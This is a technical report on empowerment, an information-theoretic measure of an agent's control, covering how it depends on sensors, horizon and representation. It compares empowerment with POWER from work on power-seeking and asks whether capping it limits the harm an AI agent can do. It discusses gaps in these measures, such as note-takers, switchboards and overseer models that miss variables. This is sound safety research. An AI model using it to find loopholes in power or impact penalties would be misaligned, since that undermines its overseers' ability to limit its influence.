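Song and colleagues' estimate of empowerment in Gridworld hardly changed when a language model reworded the state descriptions. The test changed only the wording and kept the facts that someone had already chosen to include. A different choice of facts could have given the same agent, in the same cell and with the same moves, an empowerment anywhere from zero bits to the maximum its actions allow.

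A robot's empowerment is therefore defined only for a particular set of sensors, set of actions and horizon, and changing any of these can change the value. The pushable box on the grid raised empowerment only if the agent could sense it, even though the agent could bring about the same arrangements either way. Salge and colleagues point out that sensing an immovable box makes no difference to empowerment, because the agent has no influence over where the box is.

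### Merging states and adding variables

A general rule of information theory, the data-processing inequality, covers such changes. Suppose somebody works out a coarser description T from the state S, without looking at the action A. Then T can't carry more information about the action than S does:

I(A; T) ≤ I(A; S).

To see why, split the information that S and T together carry about A in two ways:

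I(A; S, T) = I(A; S) + I(A; T | S) = I(A; T) + I(A; S | T).

T depends on the action A only through S, so T adds no information about A once S is known, and I(A; T | S) = 0. Therefore I(A; T) = I(A; S) − I(A; S | T). Because I(A; S | T) is never negative, I(A; T) is at most I(A; S). This holds for every way of choosing actions, so the maximum of I(A; T), which is the empowerment computed with T, is at most the empowerment computed with S. Takahashi and Hayashi use the same inequality to bound how much a machine can learn about its environment.

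Empowerment therefore cannot rise when states are merged or fall when a variable is added, because anyone could get the old description back by ignoring the new variable.

Suppose an agent in a deterministic world chooses among five options at each step and can be in any of 64 cells after ten steps. The cells form eight zones of eight cells each. The weather stands for anything the agent can't affect. The figures were calculated for this report.

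| What counts as the state | Outcomes the agent can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cell | 64 | 6 bits |
| Zone only | 8 | 3 bits |
| Weather only | 1 | 0 bits |
| Exact cell and weather | 64 | 6 bits |
| Exact cell and a record of all ten choices | 9,765,625 | 23.2 bits |

The zones don't have to be the same size. If one of them contained 57 cells and the other seven contained one each, the agent could choose among eight zones and would still have 3 bits of empowerment. So a description can be detailed about one small area and vague about everywhere else, and nobody could tell this from the number.

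When outcomes are partly random, adding a variable to the state can raise empowerment even if the agent can't influence that variable. In the noisy world of left and right, the agent gets the opposite of what it chose one time in ten, and its empowerment is 0.53 bits. Suppose the state also includes a light that comes on whenever such a swap happens. The light alone is worth 0 bits, because the agent has no control over it. But the outcome and the light together reveal which action the agent took, so empowerment rises to 1 bit (own calculation). The agent still ends up on the wrong side one time in ten. Empowerment rises because the agent's actions are easier to identify, which mutual information doesn't distinguish from better control over the outcome.

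### A record of every action

If the state includes a record of the agent's choices, every action sequence leads to a different state. Ten choices among five actions then give 10 × log₂ 5 = 23.2 bits, the maximum possible for these actions. The agent would have 23.2 bits even if its actions changed nothing except the record.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses this problem when considering a penalty on empowerment to keep a robot from gaining influence. The paper points out that if someone nearby writes down what the robot does, the robot has maximum empowerment even if its impact is low. This result is correct under the definition, because the robot determines what is written. It is unwelcome because most people who ask how much control a robot has don't mean control over someone's notes.

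The agent can also be its own note-taker. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues let any function of what happens after the agent starts acting, such as the agent's memory, replace the final sensor reading. Under that version, an agent that remembers its last ten choices has 23.2 bits of empowerment. Language-model agents often have such a record, because the text they write becomes part of the text they read next. Suppose an agent writes a message of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the conversation counts as part of the state, the agent has about 1,561 bits of empowerment, whether or not anyone reads the message (own calculation). The retail agents on τ-bench were a milder case, because their invalid tool calls produced varied error messages.

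A complete record also makes it impossible to compare states. Two-step empowerment was 3.70 bits on open ground and 2.58 bits in a corner, but with a record it is 4.64 bits in both (own calculation). Agents that can do and perceive everything have no reason to prefer one state to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods in the Trojan War, who had to act through human fighters of limited power. Empowerment is informative only if sensing and acting have limits, and they left the choice of suitable limits to further research.

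### Resolution and noise

Positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so whoever calculates empowerment has to decide how small a difference counts. Suppose an agent can set a slider anywhere along a one-metre rail without error. Reading the slider to the nearest centimetre gives about 100 positions, or 6.64 bits, and reading it to the nearest tenth of a millimetre gives about 10,000, or 13.29 bits. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds 3.32 bits, so empowerment grows without limit as precision increases.

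The choice of resolution can also reverse a comparison between two unchanged agents. An agent with ten on-off switches has 10 bits of empowerment, more than the slider gives at the coarser resolution and less than it gives at the finer one (own calculation).

Takahashi and Hayashi recommend either rounding the outcome to a stated resolution or assuming a stated amount of sensor noise. These methods differ slightly, because rounding separates two very close positions if a boundary lies between them, whereas noise blurs all neighbouring positions. Takahashi and Hayashi also want researchers to use the same convention for every system they compare. That is easy enough for two robot arms but much harder for an arm and a program that edits files, because no number of millimetres corresponds to one altered file.

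Heat and imperfect sensors limit the resolution of real devices, so empowerment would have a finite value even if nobody chose a resolution. Most of the bits in that value would probably come from differences too small for anyone to care about. Classical control theory avoids the dependence on resolution by counting the dimensions that an agent can influence and observe. The slider has one such dimension at every resolution, but a slider that travels only a millimetre also has one, so the count doesn't distinguish strong control from weak.

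Amodei and colleagues, discussing penalties for changing the environment, note that a spinning fan is either a constant environment or one that never stops changing, depending on the representation. The choice of representation also affects empowerment. Suppose an agent can switch the fan on at any one of ten steps, or not at all, and the fan then keeps turning by 30 degrees per step. If the state includes only whether the fan is on, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the state includes the angle of the blades, which shows when the agent pressed the switch, the agent has 3.46 bits (own calculation).

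### Sensors selected for empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary search to select an agent's sensor. The agent moved on an infinite grid, and a source at the centre emitted a signal that weakened with the square of the distance. The sensor compared the signal at up to 20 sampling points around the agent and registered which point had the strongest. Each sensor's score was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each sampling point. In each generation, the search kept the five highest-scoring sensors and made altered copies by adding or deleting sampling points. The researchers ran the search at least ten times for each of six starting positions, with 1,000 generations per run.

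The reverse experiment used a fixed sensor with 16 possible readings, which roughly indicated the direction of the source. The search then chose up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells in either direction.

| Starting position | Best evolved sensor | Best evolved actions |
|---|---|---|
| At the source (0, 0) | 4.32 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (10, 0) | 4.32 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (10, 10) | 3.91 bits | 4.00 bits |
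| (20, 0) | 3.25 bits | 2.81 bits |
| (20, 10) | 2.86 bits | 2.81 bits |
| (20, 20) | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |

In the sensor experiment, the agent could reach 41 cells in four steps from any position, so a sensor for exact position would have given 5.36 bits at all six starting positions (own calculation). The evolved sensors gave less, as the data-processing inequality requires, since their readings depended on the agent's actions only through its position. Near the source, the agent reached the maximum for 20 possible readings, log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. At (20, 20), it had only 2.81 bits, equivalent to seven reliable readings. The fall therefore reflects a difference in what the agent could sense about its movements, not in how freely it could move.

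The search also changed what the sensors measured. Near the source, the sampling points clustered around it, so the sensor registered the agent's displacement from the source. Farther away, the points were arranged to pick up the source's direction. Neither quantity had been specified in advance. This was a success for a project about how animals come to have suitable senses, but it is a reason for caution for anyone who wants a fixed measure, because maximising empowerment also changed which quantity it referred to.

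When Klyubin and colleagues allowed longer jumps, four actions were enough to reach 4 bits at all six positions, the maximum for a sensor with 16 possible readings. They also describe an animal that lives in complete darkness, for which having eyes is a disadvantage. Selection for empowerment would remove the eyes unless the animal could produce a flash that its eyes could see. It would then keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

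Designers can make use of this dependence. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on moving around could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone. The designer then guides the agent by choosing the sensor instead of specifying a reward.

### The choice of horizon

With a long enough horizon, all cells in a closed maze have the same empowerment, as the calculation for 100 cells showed. In some environments, though, empowerment doesn't approach a limit as the horizon grows. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in Appendix A, a small deterministic world in which empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd.

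A hall with two side rooms has the same property. Suppose the agent must move at every step, either from the hall to one of the rooms or from a room back to the hall. If it starts in the hall, its empowerment is 1 bit over any odd number of steps, because it can end in either room, and 0 bits over any even number, because it must end in the hall (own calculation).

An option to stay put would remove the problem in a deterministic world. The agent could then reach any state in n + 1 steps that it can reach in n, by waiting once, so the number of reachable states would never fall as n grows. The usual grid has such an option. Turner and colleagues' example therefore applies to worlds that keep changing whatever the agent does. Such worlds are common, since anything with a daily or weekly cycle is one.

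The other two panels of their figure compare two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives more control over the path the agent takes. For example, a traveller might choose between two towns for lunch and two hotels for the night. On one map, each town has a road to only one hotel, a different one for each town, while on the other, each town has roads to both. The traveller has 1 bit of empowerment over the town and 1 bit over the hotel on either map (own calculation), but may be unable to eat in the northern town and sleep in the southern hotel on the map with fewer roads. Turner and colleagues make the same point by putting a reward on one intermediate state and one later state. The agent can pursue both rewards independently in only one of their two worlds.

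They suggest a possible repair, measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole sequence of resulting states while allowing only stationary policies, which always respond to the same state in the same way. For the traveller, this gives 1 bit on the map with fewer roads and 2 bits on the other. For the hall, it gives 1 bit at every horizon, because the agent must always choose the same room. Without the restriction, the agent could choose again on every visit to the hall, and the value would grow without limit, reaching 5 bits after ten steps (own calculation).

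The repair works in both cases, but a measure restricted to stationary policies doesn't count the ability of an agent with a memory to alternate between the rooms. Turner and colleagues mention the idea only briefly and prefer their own measure, POWER, which averages the best value attainable over many reward functions. They object that the horizon is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate, which determines how much less later rewards count. A discount rate is also a choice about time, but a task with rewards usually specifies one.

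### Whose state counts

An empowerment calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each outcome after each action. *Active Inference* distinguishes between objective and subjective empowerment, which differ in the probabilities they use. If an agent believes that a disconnected lift button works, it has 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the lift and 0 bits of objective empowerment. Both values still depend on someone's decision to include what the lift does in the list of outcomes.

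The paper's worked example is a maze with two arms, one containing cheese and the other an electric shock, assigned at random. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Before it looks, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so it has only two distinguishable options, entering an arm or looking at the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it looks, all three actions lead to different observations, and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm without looking, it gets the same observation forever, and its empowerment is 0 bits.

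An observer who already knows where the cheese is would calculate 1.58 bits both before and after the agent looks (own calculation). Looking at the cue changes what the agent knows about its actions, but not what each action would do. More generally, according to Salge and colleagues, average empowerment calculated without any knowledge of the current situation is never higher than the average with partial knowledge, which is never higher than the average with full knowledge. This applies when the probabilities are correct. An agent with mistaken beliefs, like the one at the lift, can overestimate its control.

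The list of outcomes matters just as much in the maze. A standard software version shows the agent's position, its reward and the cue as separate variables, with 24 possible combinations. Every action then leads to a different position, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start and looking at the cue can't increase it. To avoid this, the researchers used a smaller maze with four observations. *Active Inference* also proposes counting only the kinds of observation about which the agent has preferences. This would restore the cue's effect on empowerment in the larger maze, but it would make the measure depend on the agent's goals, which it was supposed to avoid. It would also leave out side effects that the agent doesn't care about, which may be what other people want to know about.

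Measuring empowerment through the agent's sensors leaves out effects they don't detect, like the poison in the river, and the number can change when only the sensors do. Measuring it from the agent's beliefs leaves out control that the agent hasn't discovered. A single look at a cue could make that control available, so a low value computed from beliefs is weak evidence that the agent will have little control a moment later.

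An overseer's model can include the river and the undiscovered control, but it leaves out anything the overseer didn't think of. Empowerment calculated from that model may also include control that the agent would never find. Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to state when they use the full environment state instead of the agent's observations, since the full state is available mainly in simulators. Nobody has the full state for an agent on the open internet. An overseer would have to choose some variables, such as account balances, access rights and the number of running copies of a program, and these are close to the list of resources that empowerment was supposed to replace.

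None of these is what *Active Inference* calls true empowerment, which would also have to reflect how the agent's preferences limit its actions. The paper gives no working definition of true empowerment.

### Representations learned from data

A program could perhaps learn which variables matter, so that nobody would have to choose them. Salge and colleagues describe a clear criterion for the agent's starting situation. The optimal context is the simplest description of that situation that preserves all of the agent's average empowerment. In a maze where the sensor registers how far the agent has moved from its starting cell, one-step empowerment depends only on which of the four neighbouring cells are blocked, so sixteen descriptions are enough for a maze of any size (own calculation). Klyubin and colleagues showed in 2008 that an agent can build a context of this kind from its own data.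 But the criterion takes the sensor and the actions as given, so it can't determine which outcomes should count.

The same criterion would give a poor answer if we applied it to outcomes, because any record of the actions preserves information about them. A program that searched for the description with the highest empowerment would choose to describe the notepad rather than the room. The evolved sensors came from a similar search, although there was no notepad to find.

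EELMA's compressed version of each state is also a learned representation. If it depends only on the text, the compression can't raise empowerment, by the data-processing inequality. Training determines what the compression discards. An error message that repeats the agent's action is a strong clue to which later state followed, so we should expect training to preserve such messages, and the retail results on τ-bench are consistent with this. The rewording test shows that a learned representation can recognise two descriptions of the same facts, but someone would still have to decide that error messages don't count in order to exclude them.

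## Does more empowerment mean more ability to attain goals?

High empowerment matters mainly if an agent that has it can get more done. Salge and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment motivates an agent without needing a task, and that the resulting behaviour helps with a range of goals. But they noted that an agent that maximises empowerment won't go to a low-empowerment state, even when that state is the goal. Such an agent would never deliver a parcel to a house in a dead end, for example. They left open when empowerment would help with a task specified only later.

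More empowerment means more ability to attain goals, almost by definition, if the result of every action is certain and each goal is to be in one particular state when time runs out. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. But this treats every state as a goal and all goals as equally important. If the only goal is to be in a corner of the grid, an agent already there is better placed than one on open ground, even though the one on open ground has more empowerment. And when outcomes depend on chance, empowerment is no longer simply the logarithm of the number of attainable goals.

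### Averaging over rewards

Turner and colleagues built goals into their measure from the start. They follow a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal in their theory is a reward function R, which gives each state s a number of points R(s) for every step the agent spends there. V*(s, γ) is the largest total that an agent starting in s can expect, when points that are t steps away count γᵗ times as much and γ lies between 0 and 1. For a probability distribution D over reward functions,

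POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R from D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1). The last column of the table uses a different distribution, in which only one of 1,024 states, picked at random, has a reward of 1 (own calculation).

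| States to choose from | Empowerment | POWER, random rewards | POWER, one prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.941 | 0.016 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 |

All three measures rank the four agents in the same order, but they differ in how much each extra bit of empowerment helps. With random rewards, going from 4 bits to 10 adds almost nothing, because the best of 16 options is usually nearly as good as the best of a thousand. Each extra bit matters more when there is a single prize, since it doubles the agent's chance of being able to reach it.

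A drawback of POWER is that it requires choosing a distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution that rewards only one state gives that state the highest possible POWER, even if the agent could never leave it. They therefore consider every way of assigning the same rewards to different states, and count how many assignments give one state more POWER than another. They prove that if the first state's possible futures include a copy of the second's, with the states relabelled, then at least as many assignments give the first more POWER as give the second more. This count weights every assignment equally but, as they admit, the reward functions people write aren't a random sample, because designers try to choose good ones.

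They still preferred POWER to empowerment because it gives intuitive answers in the two cases described earlier. In the world where empowerment depends on whether the horizon is even or odd, POWER settles to a single value as the agent becomes more patient. POWER also distinguishes the two maps that have the same empowerment. If each town and each hotel has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the traveller's best plan earns an average of 1.33 points on the map with all the roads and 1.23 on the other (own calculation).

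More POWER doesn't always help with a particular goal either. In one example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to more POWER is the best choice for only a third of reward functions.

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that the person has the power to win. They therefore define a variant that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward. In their example there are five end states, two of which the agent can reach only through two particular actions out of an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a value of 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that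 knows everything has 5/6 (own calculation). Empowerment as usually defined makes the same assumption, but this correction cannot be applied to it because it does not involve a reward.

### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues kept the goal-free definition and asked what it implies about rewards. In their version, the agent picks a skill and follows it, stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step. Each policy gives a probability distribution over the states where the agent might stop. The set of all these distributions describes the futures available to the agent from its starting state.

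They prove that potential empowerment is the radius of this set, the KL divergence from its centre to the furthest possible future. This is the dual formula used earlier for upper bounds, with whole futures in place of action sequences. The skills that achieve the maximum all lie at this distance from the centre. They are also extreme points of the set, meaning no mixture of other futures could produce them.

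Suppose an agent can reach any of four exits with certainty, and only where it ends up counts. The centre is an even mixture of the four exits, and each exit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits away from it. If the agent starts afresh each time and picks a skill at random, it needs four attempts on average to reach a given exit, but only one if it commits to the right skill. Committing therefore reduces the attempts by a factor of four, and the logarithm of that factor is the same 2 bits. Ji and colleagues show that empowerment is always the average logarithm of this saving, for the best set of skills.

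This helps to explain why doorways have high empowerment. In an 8-by-8 grid divided by a wall with an opening, the opening had high empowerment when γ was 0.95, because choosing a side there quickly leads to quite different places. When γ was 0.5, which meant the agent usually stopped within a step or two, the middle of each half also had high empowerment.

The radius also connects the two theories. If one set of futures contains a relabelled copy of another, its radius is at least as large. So wherever Turner and colleagues' voting theorem applies, the state that wins the vote has at least as much empowerment in this sense as the other (own derivation). The theories can conflict only when neither state's options contain a relabelled copy of the other's, which is probably true of most pairs of states in a complicated world.

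### What a bit guarantees

The same paper offers the best theoretical support so far for the hypothesis. An agent learns a set of skills before anyone reveals a reward. Chance then gives each state an independent, normally distributed reward with an average of zero and a variance equal to the number of states. The agent picks whichever skill earns most. Because the rewards average zero, an agent with no choice would expect nothing, so its whole expected reward J comes from being able to choose. Ji and colleagues prove that

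J ≥ I / (c √(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the mutual information between skill and later state, in nats. In bits, the guarantee is about 0.34 points of reward per bit (own calculation).

The proof compares a single skill with the average of all the skills. Once the agent knows the reward, it can choose the better of the two, and this choice helps more when the skill's distribution of future states is further from the average. If every skill's distribution were close to the average, a later state would give little information about which skill the agent had used, so high mutual information requires some of the distributions to be far from the average.

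For an agent that can reach K end states with certainty, the guarantee and the true value are as follows (own calculation, leaving out the time spent in the starting state).

| End states | Information | Guaranteed reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.37 | 7.06 |

The guarantee holds, but the bound loosens as the number of options grows. Ji and colleagues found the same in their own small examples, and found that the bound tightens as each action becomes more reliable.

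### Sharp outcomes against blurred ones

A guaranteed minimum doesn't show which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, the agent can reliably reach either of two end states, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. From the second, it can aim at any of three end states, but it reaches its target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60, which gives it 0.57 bits. They conclude that the agent with three unreliable options has the higher expected reward, 0.95 points against 0.80 (own calculation of the figures).

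The reversal in this example comes from how the rewards are scaled. Their variance equals the number of end states, so rewards vary more for the agent with three options. If the variance is 1 in both cases, the agent with two fully reliable options expects slightly more, 0.56 points against 0.55. Even then, a small change to the numbers lets the agent with less empowerment expect more. If the agent with three options hits its target 80% of the time, it has only 0.66 bits but expects 0.59 points, more than the 0.56 of the agent with a full bit (own calculation).

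Errors can reduce empowerment proportionally more than they reduce expected reward. In the noisy world of left and right, an error rate of 10% cut empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53, a loss of almost half. The same errors reduce the expected gain from choosing by only 20% (own calculation), because the agent still gets what it chose nine times in ten. Comparing agents by empowerment will therefore underrate those that are slightly unreliable but have many options.

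Ji and colleagues prove that, when states vary continuously, arbitrarily many distinguishable skills fit into an arbitrarily small region. Empowerment can therefore grow without limit while the possible gain in reward shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose an agent can put a slider at any of 1,024 points within a millimetre, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most one point per metre, the best and worst positions differ by no more than a thousandth of a point. An agent that can only choose between the two ends of a one-metre rail has just 1 bit of empowerment but may gain a whole point (own calculation).

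This result concerns smooth rewards, and many goals aren't smooth. Less than a millimetre can decide whether a key turns in a lock.

They also drop the assumption that rewards are spread evenly over the states. In their construction, an agent can choose among any number of distinguishable end states, but these states always give the same reward, so being able to choose doesn't increase the agent's reward.

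Rewards that occur in only a few states don't necessarily have this effect. If one of 1,024 reachable states holds the only prize, the agent can go there, but the theorem no longer guarantees a gain. In the theorem's more general form, the guaranteed reward is proportional to the square root of the smallest variance that the reward has in any direction, which is zero if even one state never carries a reward. Whether the agent gains then depends on whether its skills can reach the rewarded states, which empowerment doesn't measure.

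### Counting goals that a person could attain

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use goals that a person either attains or doesn't, instead of rewards. In their setting, a robot assists the person without knowing which of N possible goals the person has. The robot's behaviour is part of the person's environment.

They take their measure of attainment from Heitzig and Potham, who proposed it earlier in 2026. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they were pursuing it. (A discount for delay is optional.) Individual power combines these probabilities:

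individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all N goals and ζ is a number no smaller than 1. If the person can attain four goals with certainty, individual power is 2 bits. If they can attain none, it is minus infinity. The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. With ζ = 1, four goals at even odds are worth 1 bit, the same as two certain goals and two impossible ones. With ζ = 2, the four uncertain goals are worth 0 bits and the two certain ones are still worth 1 (own calculation). Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1, so that reliable attainment counts for more.

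Like POWER, this measure needs an input that empowerment doesn't, in this case a list of candidate goals, and a different list gives a different number. It also needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal. That model may include the person's mistakes, so individual power can be low for someone who has good options but doesn't know how to use them.

To compare this measure with empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce a quantity that lies between the two, called goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the person's goal and the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states that follows. An observer who starts out thinking all N goals are equally likely would learn this many bits about the goal, on average, by watching the trajectory. Goal revelation is 0 if the person behaves the same way whatever they want, and it can't exceed log₂ N.

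It can fall below that limit because different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours may lead to trajectories that look the same. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, however skilfully the person acts.

### A chain of inequalities

Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

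The attainment floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose that no trajectory can satisfy two goals at once. An observer can then guess a person's goal by checking which goal the trajectory satisfied, and this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain anyone can remain about something they can guess with a given accuracy. With ζ = 1 and an average success rate of c, it gives

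floor = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. For four goals, the floor is 2 bits if the person always succeeds, 1.37 bits if they succeed 90% of the time, 0.21 bits at 50%, and 0 at 25%, which is no better than chance (own calculation). Above that point, more individual power always means a higher floor.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Directed information here is what the person's actual behaviour contributes to the trajectory. It may be larger than goal revelation, because people also vary their behaviour in ways unrelated to their goal. Suppose a person heads for one of four rooms and tosses a coin to choose between two equally good corridors. The trajectory shows both the room and the corridor, so the directed information is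 3 bits, but only 2 of them concern the goal (own calculation). If the person always pursues a given goal in the same way, the two quantities are equal.

The last link holds because empowerment is a maximum over every possible behaviour, including the person's own.

According to the paper's disclosure, a language model carried out the derivations under the direction of one of the three researchers. This matters less than it would for a long and delicate proof, because each step is a standard inequality or an application of one, and anyone can check the small cases by hand.

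### A board full of switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show that the chain can't be reversed. A person is in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person has three steps and wants to enter one particular room. The robot can connect either the doors or the switches, but not both.

If the robot connects the switches, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The doors stay shut, so the person can't attain any of the four goals, and goal revelation is 0.

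If the robot connects the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. The person can attain every goal with certainty, and goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the switches instead.

The example also holds if we count only the final states after three steps, as the original definition does. The person can produce 64 patterns on the board but end in only five places, so the switches still give more empowerment, 6 bits against 2.32. If we count whole trajectories, a board with two switches is enough, with 27 trajectories against 13 (own calculation). The difference grows without limit as we add switches or time.

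Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that even if the person used the board, for example to signal which room they want, those signals could reveal at most 2 bits, far fewer than the 9 the robot is credited with. Leaving the switches out of the state would reverse the robot's choice, but whoever does that must already know that the person cares about rooms and not about switches, so the description of the state would depend on knowing the person's goals.

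Real environments contain many things like the switches. People care whether a room is clean, but rarely where each speck of dust is. The arrangements someone could bring about vastly outnumber those anyone wants, so an agent that maximises empowerment has many ways to increase it without becoming better able to attain anyone's goals.

### Swapped buttons

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person has one of two goals, and the interface delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, since the trajectory identifies the goal except when the interface fails. If somebody swaps the connections, so that a person who pursues either goal gets the other one, the success rate falls from 90% to zero. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap learns exactly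 as much as before.

Empowerment is also 0.9 bits in both cases (own calculation). Reddy, Levine and Dragan had noticed a simpler version of this in 2022, in which shuffling the keys of an interface does not change the mutual information between a user's commands and the next state.

This case is a less serious problem than the switchboard if the agent can learn. A person who discovered the swap would press the other button and again succeed 90% of the time. Individual power falls to minus infinity only because it is calculated from the person's present way of pursuing each goal. POWER, which assumes the best possible policy, wouldn't change. So the swap shows that empowerment can differ from what an agent can achieve with its current knowledge, while the switchboard shows that it can differ even from what a perfectly informed agent could achieve. The swap probably matters less when assessing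 a capable AI system, which may work out the connections quickly.

### Fifty thousand random states

Both examples were designed to be extreme. To test cases that weren't, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used the 50,000 random channels mentioned earlier, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Each channel represents one state, and 50 states make up an environment. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal.

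The average empowerment was 0.585 bits. Of this, 0.497 bits was goal revelation, and the attainment floor was 0.274 bits. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. An observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Most of the remaining uncertainty was due to noisy outcomes, and only 0.138 bits came from goals that shared the same best action.

The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. This is substantial agreement, since picking at random among 50 states would give 2%. When the two states differed, they still tended to be close. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

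The comparison with attainment is more relevant to the hypothesis. The attainment floor orders these states as individual power does, and its rank correlation with empowerment was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. If we ignore ties, this means empowerment and attainment put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order (own calculation). The rank correlation between goal revelation and empowerment fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

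As the researchers point out, this set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there is nothing like the switchboard, and nobody has swapped any connections. On the other hand, random tables lack the regularities of real environments, where one action may be useful for many purposes. The simulation shows that empowerment can be a fair guide to attainment when all the outcomes matter. It doesn't show how often that condition holds, but the uneven correlations between empowerment and reward in language-model agents suggest that it often doesn't.

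### What attainment requires

An agent that can reliably attain many distinct goals does need empowerment, and the chain gives the minimum amount. For 1,000 mutually exclusive goals, that minimum is as follows (own calculation).

| Success rate for each goal | Least possible empowerment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.97 bits |
| 90% | 8.50 bits |
| 50% | 3.98 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |

No such table exists for the opposite direction. With the switchboard, an agent can have arbitrarily many bits of empowerment and still be unable to attain any goal. Ji and colleagues' guarantee holds only when rewards are spread over every state.

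The minimum applies only to closed-loop empowerment over whole trajectories, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, and not to the original open-loop measure. In the earlier example of the coin and the lamp, an agent that sees the coin first can attain either goal, a lit lamp or a dark one, with certainty, but its open-loop empowerment over the lamp is 0 bits.

The goals must also be distinct. If one trajectory can satisfy many goals, an agent may attain them all without controlling anything, like somebody who wants the sun to rise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a separate bound for overlapping goals, which compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often a trajectory would satisfy a randomly chosen goal anyway. With P for the first rate and Q for the second,

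goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

If people attain their goals 90% of the time and a random goal would come true 20% of the time, goal revelation and empowerment are each at least 1.65 bits. If a random goal would come true 90% of the time, the lower bound is 0 (own calculation). A high success rate is therefore evidence of control only to the extent that it exceeds the rate at which random goals would come true.

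## Does a cap on empowerment limit the harm an agent can do?

Most researchers who use empowerment want to raise it, but in 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested that a designer might want to lower it by subtracting it from the agent's reward. Their example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never intends to use the water there, they would rather it didn't get into a position where it could easily do damage. A penalty on empowerment seems to fit because empowerment depends on what the robot could do next, not on what it does. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and a key would raise it, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to leave the key alone.

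They add that the idea wouldn't quite work as written, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, not how large its effects are. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts electrical power to a million houses gets at most 1 bit from that choice, the same as from choosing whether to switch on a lamp. A console with a separate switch for each house could give the agent up to a million bits, although the worst blackout would be no bigger (own calculation). Empowerment can also overstate the danger, as with the note-taker who gives a harmless robot maximum empowerment.

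So an agent with little empowerment may still do harm. But a cap does rule out some things, and we can work out which from published results.

### What a cap guarantees

A cap on empowerment limits the number of outcomes an agent can choose between. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a chain of inequalities from attainment to empowerment, which implies that an agent that can bring about any of N mutually exclusive outcomes with certainty has at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. A cap of 3 bits therefore allows at most eight such outcomes. If the agent succeeds only 90% of the time, the same cap allows up to 14 outcomes, and at 50% it allows up to 254 (own calculation). The cap doesn't restrict which outcomes these are, so they could all be disasters.

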